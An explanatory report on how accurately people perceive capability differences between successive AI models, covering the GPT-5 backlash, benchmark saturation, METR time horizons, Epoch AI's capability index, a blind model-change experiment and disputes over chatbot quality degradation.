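# How accurately people perceive capability differences between successive AI models

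## What it means to judge a new model correctly

Companies often replace the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each time, users, outside experts and governments judge how much more the new model can do than the old one. Their judgments sometimes conflict with test results. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and many users called the upgrade a step back. But GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 on tests. The research group Epoch AI reported a 25-fold increase in the length of task the model can finish half the time.

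Judgments of GPT-5 clashed partly because people compared it with different models, and these comparisons can all be right. A model generation is a released model considered as the successor or predecessor of another, whatever its version number, and GPT-5 had several predecessors. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4, from March 2023. The people complaining on Reddit compared it with GPT-4o and o3, later OpenAI models that ChatGPT had offered until that week. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, compared it with its rivals at the time and saw an ordinary step: it was about level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a set of PhD-level science questions, and no better than Grok 4 on a test of symbolic puzzles.

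The intervals between generations have shrunk too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index of test scores for about a year, but the median time at the top since then has been about seven weeks. Someone who tries every release sees many small improvements where someone who returns after a year sees one large one, so their accounts can differ even when both are honest.

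### Capability and preference

A second source of confusion is that people judge more than ability. Capability means what a model can do when someone uses it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task whenever it "tried". The account does not require believing that a model makes an effort. A poor answer to a careless prompt therefore does not show that the capability is missing.

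Preference is which of two answers, or two models, a person likes better. People prefer models for their warmth, brevity or familiar manner. These are good reasons, but they have little to do with whether the new model can handle harder work.

Public reactions to a release mix the two with much that is neither. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and compared the mood before and after each release. After GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3. Some posts alleged worse performance, while others mourned GPT-4o as a lost companion or objected to a forced upgrade. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are not happy with GPT-5 launch* also noted a cap of 200 messages a week on the version that reasons at length,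 a complaint about access.

In the same study, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had the worst reception, even though many of the same forums admired its technical ability. Negative posts rose by 16 points, largely because so many people wanted to try it that they kept running into errors and downtime. Anthropic's Claude 4 had the best reception, and it arrived just as the company opened its coding tool, Claude Code, to the public. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's AI forums probably attract keener and more technical users than the general public. But even a perfect sample of users wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that sentiment after a launch measures how the launch went rather than how capable the model is.

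### Four questions

"Is the new model better?" usually runs four questions together:

1. Has anything changed?
2. Which model is better?
3. By how much?
4. What can the new model do that the old one could not?

A hypothetical bookkeeper sends a model twenty requests a week, all for letters to customers. A year ago the bookkeeper also asked it to reconcile the annual accounts, got nonsense, and never asked again. The developer then replaces the model. The new one writes the letters without errors, as the old one did, but in a stiffer tone. It could also reconcile the accounts if asked.

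The bookkeeper notices the stiffer tone and correctly concludes that something has changed. The bookkeeper prefers the old letters, which is a matter of taste, but also calls the new model worse, which is wrong if "better" means getting more work right. The judgment that there is "hardly any difference" is accurate only for letters. The bookkeeper has no evidence about new abilities and would probably say there are none. A colleague who has read only the announcement might correctly call the new model much better, but then give it a tax dispute that it cannot handle.

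A little notation keeps the questions apart. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write t(x, f(x)) = 1 when model f answers question x correctly, and 0 when it does not. If p(x) is the share of all requests that ask x, the model's overall score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)), summed over every question x.

The better model is the one with the higher sum, and the size of the gain is the difference between the two sums. New abilities, by contrast, are the set of questions for which t is 0 with the old model and 1 with the new one. When a model learns to answer a rare request, the overall score hardly changes because p(x) is tiny, but the request still joins this set and may matter a great deal.

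### Why new abilities matter most and show least

Decisions about safety usually depend on which tasks a model can do. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to be able to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human help. An average score does not show whether a model can do this. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and later wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" for its Astra model, which was then unreleased.

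The size of a gain on single tasks can be a poor guide to how much a new model has improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on single hacking tasks and found mostly modest differences: 100% against 94% in simulated network attacks, 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% against 51% in evasion. Sol had left little room for improvement on the first two. But Astra also solved a longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, an advance that the single-task scores did not show.

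The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", suddenly making many harder coding problems solvable. Even AI developers cannot always predict when a model will cross such a line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities as those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

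Ordinary use is a bad way to find these differences because people, like the bookkeeper, stop asking for what failed last time. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how a user's understanding of a system goes out of date when the developer updates it. The paper also reports that people often do worse at first with an updated system and recover as they adjust, so a user's first week may be the least informative.

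People could in principle make up for this by inferring a model's untried abilities from the ones they have tried, but they are not good at it. Vafa and colleagues asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They gathered 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly paired questions, people did not revise their estimate. This is often sensible, but it means that a user who has seen a model write good letters for a month may learn nothing about how well it does accounts. When mistakes have serious consequences, people drew overconfident conclusions about the largest models from short interactions. The survey used exam-style questions and did not name the models, so it is only indirect evidence of how people compare generations.

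People infer what an AI can do from what they know of other people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises research showing that people also assume that what is hard for a human is hard for a language model. Someone who sees a model get a simple question wrong will then assume it can't do difficult tasks, including ones it can do.

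Vafa and colleagues show that a user can correctly report that a new model makes more mistakes for them, even if it can answer everything the old one could and more. Suppose the old model can only do arithmetic, and the new one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the old model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. The same user, impressed by the new model, gives it all kinds of math problems and gets many errors. The researchers prove that for any such pair of models, provided neither is perfect or hopeless, some pattern of use makes the weaker one perform better.

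### Three groups of judges

Users judge a new model by how it answers their own prompts. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, most commonly for basic information search. Similarly, OpenAI reports that users seek practical guidance, information or help with writing in three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations, and that coding is a niche use. If the old model already answered such requests well, a much stronger one will look about the same to them.

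Many users are also not using the newest model. By OpenAI's count, which Axios reported, ChatGPT has more than 50 million paying subscribers among its more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one in eighteen. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in 2026 of a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability" and added that many people base their view on a single session with the free version. Willison gave the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older and weaker model than people assume of an AI they can talk to. OpenAI calls the gap between what models can do and what most people do with them a "capability overhang". The company has an interest in people using its products more, but its figures do show a gap in use, with the typical power user using seven times as much of the models' "thinking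 power" as the typical user.

Experts can set tasks in their own field that are hard enough to separate two models, but they can still be late to notice a change. In *November Inflection* (2026), Fowler describes writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, without realising at the time that it was the last. Experts also don't always measure carefully. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison recalled that the title of "best" model changed hands five times around November 2025, "depending mostly on vibes". A programmer who judges models correctly on code also learns very little about how good they are at chemistry.

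Policymakers probably see mostly reports and headlines, though this is a guess based on what people write for them, since good evidence on what they read is scarce. Reports are careful but slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, a gap longer than the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays in the lead. Headlines appear faster, and after GPT-5 launched, many presented it as a sign that AI progress was hitting a wall, which Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* disputed at the time. Some models are also unavailable to nearly everyone. In July 2026, Axios noted that only a small number of trusted organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos.

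### A yardstick outside the judge

Checking the accuracy of any of these judgements requires a standard that does not come from the judge. A self-report, meaning a person's own estimate of what a model did for their work, cannot be that standard because it is the judgement being checked. Agreement among many people does not solve the problem if they all share the same source of error, such as anchoring, the pull that a starting value exerts on a later judgement. *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced GPT-5 as "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything". If people measured the model against that promise, their judgements would not be independent of one another, however many people agreed.

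The right standard for a judgment depends on the question. A judgment about whether the model has changed can be checked against a record of which model was running. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), participants matched historical photographs using search results from either an older or a newer face-recognition model, and only the experimenters knew which. A comparison is blind when the model's identity is hidden from the judge like this. When two language models answer the same prompt, a blind comparison removes the influence of the name and shows which answer people prefer, but it doesn't show which answer is correct unless the judge can tell.

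The usual measure of which model is more capable, and by how much, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. But benchmarks have faults. Epoch AI concedes that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and real-world usefulness or risk.

Testing for new abilities requires someone who knows how to get the best out of both models to give each of them tasks that the old one failed. Even then, a failure proves less than a success. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that results depend heavily on the examples chosen and on how the user words the request, which makes it especially hard to establish that a model lacks a capability.

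## Measuring the real difference between two models

The simplest way to compare two models is to give both the same benchmark and subtract one score from the other. This works well for mid-range scores but understates improvement near the top. An increase from 90% to 95% is only 5 points but halves the errors, while an increase from 30% to 60% is 30 points and removes fewer than half of them.

Instead of counting errors, statisticians often compare odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A rise from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, from 9 to 19, while a rise from 30% to 60% multiplies them by 3.5. The second gain is still larger, but by much less than the factor of six in percentage points. The size of a gain therefore depends on the measure used, even with one benchmark and two models.

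### How saturation hides progress

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that further gains no longer show. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so a test that suited one of these models was often saturated by the time its successor came out.

After GPT-5's release, a New Scientist journalist wrote that on many benchmarks it improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Asked by Obsolete which benchmarks, the journalist named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. GPT-5 would have needed 128% to match the earlier gain. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5's gain in points was less than half of GPT-4's, but it made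 a larger proportional cut in unsolved problems, leaving a fifth as many as GPT-4, which had left a third as many as GPT-3.

Earlier OpenAI models had left little room for GPT-5 to score higher on some benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that o3 had scored 93% on MMLU and o4-mini, a smaller model, had scored 99% on HumanEval. The o4-mini score is higher than GPT-5's, probably because people ran the test differently. When scores are close to 100%, such differences in testing can affect them more than differences between the models do.

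Benchmarks where scores are not yet near the maximum can show larger differences. *Obsolete* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software repositories, GPT-4 Turbo (a late-2023 version of GPT-4) solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

### Putting different tests on one scale

If every test wears out within a few years, comparing distant generations means linking old tests to new ones. A capability index does this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses a method similar to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and relates them by an S-shaped curve:

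expected score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The number α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the known scores.

To illustrate the linking, suppose an old model scores 50% on an old exam. Its successor scores 90% on that exam but only 10% on a new, harder one. The latest model scores 50% on the new exam and has never taken the old one. If α is 1 for both exams, a score of 90% means that capability exceeds difficulty by 2.2, and a score of 10% means that it falls short by 2.2. The successor is therefore 2.2 above the old model, and the latest model is 2.2 above the successor. But the latest model would score about 99% on the old exam, so anyone who had only that exam would see a gain of 40 points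 followed by a gain of 9.

The index scale has no natural zero, so two scores can be compared by their difference but not by their ratio. Because a score means little by itself, Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark results. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 on the index and solved 8% of a private set of very hard math problems, while GPT-5 mini scored about three points higher and solved 19%.

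The index also reduces capability to a single number. A model that improves greatly at code but not at all at chemistry gets a moderate rise in its score, which doesn't reflect its progress in either subject. Epoch AI calls the work an "early attempt" and lists making scores properly comparable as one of the remaining tasks.

### Measuring in human working time

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a unit that is easier to grasp, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds.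 One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
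3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task.
4. The 50% horizon is h, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half.

The number β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β equal to 1 should succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

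A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times suit someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so a model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. Its success rate also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and succeeded some of the time on the rest.

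The ratio of two models' time horizons is a safer measure of their difference than either horizon alone. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in the horizons are highly correlated, since a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying the human task times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed their doubling time by as much as 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

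### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Epoch AI used time horizons to compare three generations of models that share almost no useful benchmarks. It calculated that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The table adds the scores that Obsolete collected.

| Yardstick | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
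| SWE-bench Verified | no score | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| 50% time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came at similar rates. The first was 36-fold, or 5.2 doublings in 34 months, which is one doubling every 6.6 months. The second was 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings in 29 months, which is one every 6.2 months. These rates are too close to show that progress slowed or sped up, especially since METR could no longer get the original GPT-3 and tested a substitute that OpenAI advertises as equivalent.

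The same measure also supports many of the people who were disappointed. Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, so GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's but only about 1.25 times as long as that of o3, which ChatGPT's paying users already had. At the time, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, and wrote that this faster progress "didn't involve any very large jumps".

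Epoch AI attaches several caveats to its comparison. To capture progress as people perceived it, Epoch AI chose benchmarks that the AI community cited widely in each period, especially those on which the earlier model struggled. This left room for a large gain each time, so large gains on different tests don't show that the models improved equally. Epoch AI also lacked scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the benchmarks and used later versions, in one case GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Later versions were generally stronger, so the comparison probably understates GPT-5's gain on those benchmarks. The comparison also uses raw percentage points, which Epoch AI acknowledges are a poor measure of progress near the top of a scale.

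Equal multiples of time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, so the increase to GPT-5's two hours includes most of the range where difficulty barely rises.

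Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's original figures, so GPT-5's lead in ability changed little. METR's ratios therefore remain a reasonable guide to how far apart two models are in ability, but they are less reliable as a guide to the length of task each model can do.

### Whether benchmark gains overstate useful ones

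All these measures favour tasks that a computer can mark. Sceptics argue that AI improves fastest on such tasks, and that scores therefore rise faster than the models' practical usefulness. *How to game the METR plot* argued that companies train their models on much the same kinds of problem as those in METR's tests, such as cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. It also counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon.

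OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, models that write and run code with little supervision, speed up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

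Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared real-work data from OpenAI and Google with horizons calculated from Epoch AI's index. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

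Part of this gap comes from measuring the horizon at 80% success. If more than a fifth of real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or a vague request, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibilities that the index is the wrong measure and that Anthropic, whose data are mostly absent, is far ahead. The 80% horizon can also be tiny when success depends only weakly on length (a small β). This can happen even if the model completes almost half of the tasks that take several hours, so a 33-fold gap in horizon does not mean a 33-fold gap in usefulness.

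The other main reply is that models can perform worse on some tasks and still improve at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including whether the surroundings change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled faster than on METR's own tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

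This reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Software could score even METR's messier tasks, whereas Naam's data come from work that employees wanted done. But employees probably hand over harder jobs as models improve, which would make growth look slower than it is. The sceptics have a good case that benchmark horizons overstate the length of real work a model can be trusted with. Their case that the gain from one model to the next is illusory is weaker, because four months of data from one company is weak evidence against a trend of several years.

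### The state of measurement in late 2026

METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid saturation, but by 2026 the measure had the same problem. METR enlarged its task suite in January but noted that the new version still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and wrote that it had become "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels". In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

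The choice of tasks also matters more at this end of the scale. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons stayed about the same, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40% because it had done very well on a few long public tasks. The leading models' horizons could also be about 30% too high because of uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, though METR could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

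In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They concluded that these abilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

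Yet on that same task, METR describes models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Grading the designs shows a good deal of progress in that year, all of which would be missed by asking only whether they are useful. But grading needs experts, who are slower than software and agree with one another less. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

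### How far yardsticks can differ before a judge is wrong

Sound measures of a model's ability can differ by a factor of ten or more because they measure different things. When METR tested models on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours may take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. So a maintainer could be right that a model with a two-hour horizon can do only about 15 minutes of their own work.

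The judge and the tester may also have used different systems. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower one that reasons more deeply, and a router that chooses between them. Someone whose questions mostly went to the fast model was judging a different model from the one that scored two hours and 17 minutes.

Even with these uncertainties, GPT-5 is much better at programming than the GPT-4 of 2023. Every measure that isn't saturated shows a large gain, and if the 25-fold ratio were too high by a factor of 2.3, the gain would still be 11-fold. Successive releases are harder to compare. Newsroom America reports that horizons have recently doubled every four months. At that rate, two leading models released seven weeks apart should differ by about 30%, which is less than the change in Opus 4.6's horizon when METR left out its public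 tasks. The measures are therefore too imprecise to refute a user who sees no difference between two such models.

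## Testing people blind: do they notice the change, and which model do they prefer?

Even when benchmarks are too coarse to separate two successive releases, a blind comparison can show whether people can tell them apart. The tester asks either whether the model has changed or which answer is better. People can fail to notice a change and still do fairly well at choosing the better model.

### An experiment on noticing

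Mohanty and colleagues tested directly whether people notice a change of model. They recruited 252 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had each of them run eight searches using portraits from the American Civil War. In each search, a face-recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces from a database, and the participant looked for other photographs of the same person. The software randomly picked one of two Microsoft models for each search, one from 2017 and one from 2021. From the second search onward, participants also said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search, which gave seven comparisons per person and 1,764 in all.

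The two models differed a great deal. The old model scored 0.41 on average precision, which is higher when the correct matches appear nearer the top of the list, and the new one scored 0.79. The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search, and the new one 20.

Participants reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not, so they did no better than guessing.

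Signal detection theory is a way to separate the ability to tell two situations apart from a general readiness to answer "yes". A smoke alarm that rings all day catches every fire, but nobody would call it sensitive. The theory compares the hit rate (how often people report a real change) with the false-alarm rate (how often they report a change that did not happen):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

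Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The hit rate of 56.98% gives 0.18 and the false-alarm rate of 61.62% gives 0.30, so d′ is about −0.12. A d′ of 0 means a person can't tell the difference. With a d′ of 1, someone with no bias toward either answer would be right 69% of the time.

Participants probably couldn't tell whether the model had changed. Their d′ of −0.12 is nominally worse than chance, but it is only about two standard errors below zero even if all 1,764 comparisons were independent, and seven comparisons by the same person are not. Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying changes than at recognising when the model stayed the same, but that difference arises because participants tended to answer "different". The published percentages imply that the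 model changed in about 56% of comparisons, so someone who answered "different" every time would have been right 56% of the time, while the participants were right 49% of the time.

One reason participants did so badly is that the results depended as much on the portrait as on the model. On 9 of the 20 portraits, both models got the same average precision, either perfect or zero. A participant who went from an easy portrait to an impossible one would see the results get worse whether or not the model had changed. Participants relied mainly on how accurate each model had seemed. The number of faces returned was a much better clue, and the screen displayed it for both searches, but it had no measurable effect on their answers. Speed had no measurable effect either, although the experimenters had slowed some searches to 12 seconds.

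Yet the same participants rated the new model as more accurate. Without knowing which model was which, they gave the new one an average of 33.62 and the old one 18.32 on a scale from −100 to 100. The two results are compatible because the gap is only about a quarter of the spread in ratings. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a search with the new model would be rated higher than a search with the old one about 58% of the time. That difference is too small for one person to detect by comparing two searches, but it is clear across 2,016 searches.

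Participants also benefited less from the better model than its scores would suggest. They found 63% of the available matches with the new model and 56% with the old one, and about 81% of the matches they reported with either model were correct. However, each search took them about 17 seconds less with the new model.

The high false-alarm rate is more likely to carry over to chatbots than the complete failure to detect real changes. A chatbot's characteristic tone and layout offer more clues to the model than a list of faces does, and regular users may have months of experience with it, whereas these participants had eight searches. Chatbot users would probably notice a change in style much more often than the participants noticed a change of model. Improvements in correctness are harder to notice, because chatbot users also make a different request each time and can mistake a harder request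 for a worse model.

Experienced users also disagreed in the researchers' second study, a two-week diary study with ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical portraits. The site offered both the old and new models, and users could switch between them. They knew which model was new, so the test was not blind, but they did not know how the models differed. They found the new model more useful for 54 photographs and the old one more useful for 27, and chose both for 19. Seven of the ten generally favoured the new model. One of the others called the old model "quite a bit more accurate", and another noticed little difference.

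Their explanations also conflicted. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while one trusted the old model to consider a wider range of features. One speculated that the new model could read words on the photographs. Some found the old model slower. Both models took the same time to return results, but the old one gave them more faces to look through.

### When chatbots change without notice

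Outside the laboratory, users often suspect that a company has quietly made its chatbot worse, and sometimes they are right. In late summer 2025, the blog I Like Kill Nerds complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that Claude Code "fell off a cliff", with "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Anthropic confirmed in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), that bugs had made some answers worse. One bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. Willison (2025) noted that the company had already reported a separate problem that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5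 hours.

The users as a group were right, but some of those who complained may not have encountered the bug. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, and 10% of them complain even when nothing is wrong. If a bug affects 5% of users and half of those complain, while the rate among the rest stays at 10%, complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Only 250 of them come from people the bug affected. The rise correctly signals a problem, even though about four in five of the people complaining just had ordinary bad answers. To recognize such a rise, a company needs to know how many complaints it gets when nothing is wrong.

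Anthropic had trouble with exactly this in 2026. Users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse, and the company at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
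- On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic reproduced them in its tests or its own use of the product. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when the company ran a broader set of tests.

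Users who noticed a real decline could still be wrong about the cause if they thought Anthropic had swapped in a weaker model. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. Anthropic had also explained the change to the default in a message inside the product.

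A dispute over GPT-4 in 2023 was harder to settle. In July, after weeks of complaints, OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied that the company had made the model "dumber". The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* quoted his explanation: "When you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before." If he was right, the complaints were false alarms like those Mohanty's participants often raised. But according to the Genetic Literacy Project, OpenAI employees wrote a week later that although most measures had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

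*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The result that drew the most attention was on identifying prime numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the original test of 500 numbers, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all the numbers were prime. They said the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent collapse was only a change in which answer the model guessed.

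Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which supports half of the objection. But a March version that always guessed "prime" could not have scored 84%, so the other half looks wrong, at least for this prompt. GPT-4's accuracy at counting "happy numbers" (numbers that reach 1 when you repeatedly add the squares of their digits) also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 improved at both tasks over the same months.

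The prompt for the prime questions included an instruction to work step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but only 4 in June, because it just answered yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version's accuracy dropped to 59.6%, while the June version's hardly changed. So the June version had largely stopped following one instruction, which does not show that it could no longer do the arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was "no evidence of capability degradation" and that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability. However, users who kept their old prompts were right to say that the answers had become worse.

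None of this shows whether the people complaining in July were right. Many of them had pointed to a difference between GPT-4 in ChatGPT and GPT-4 through the API, and Chen and colleagues tested only the API.

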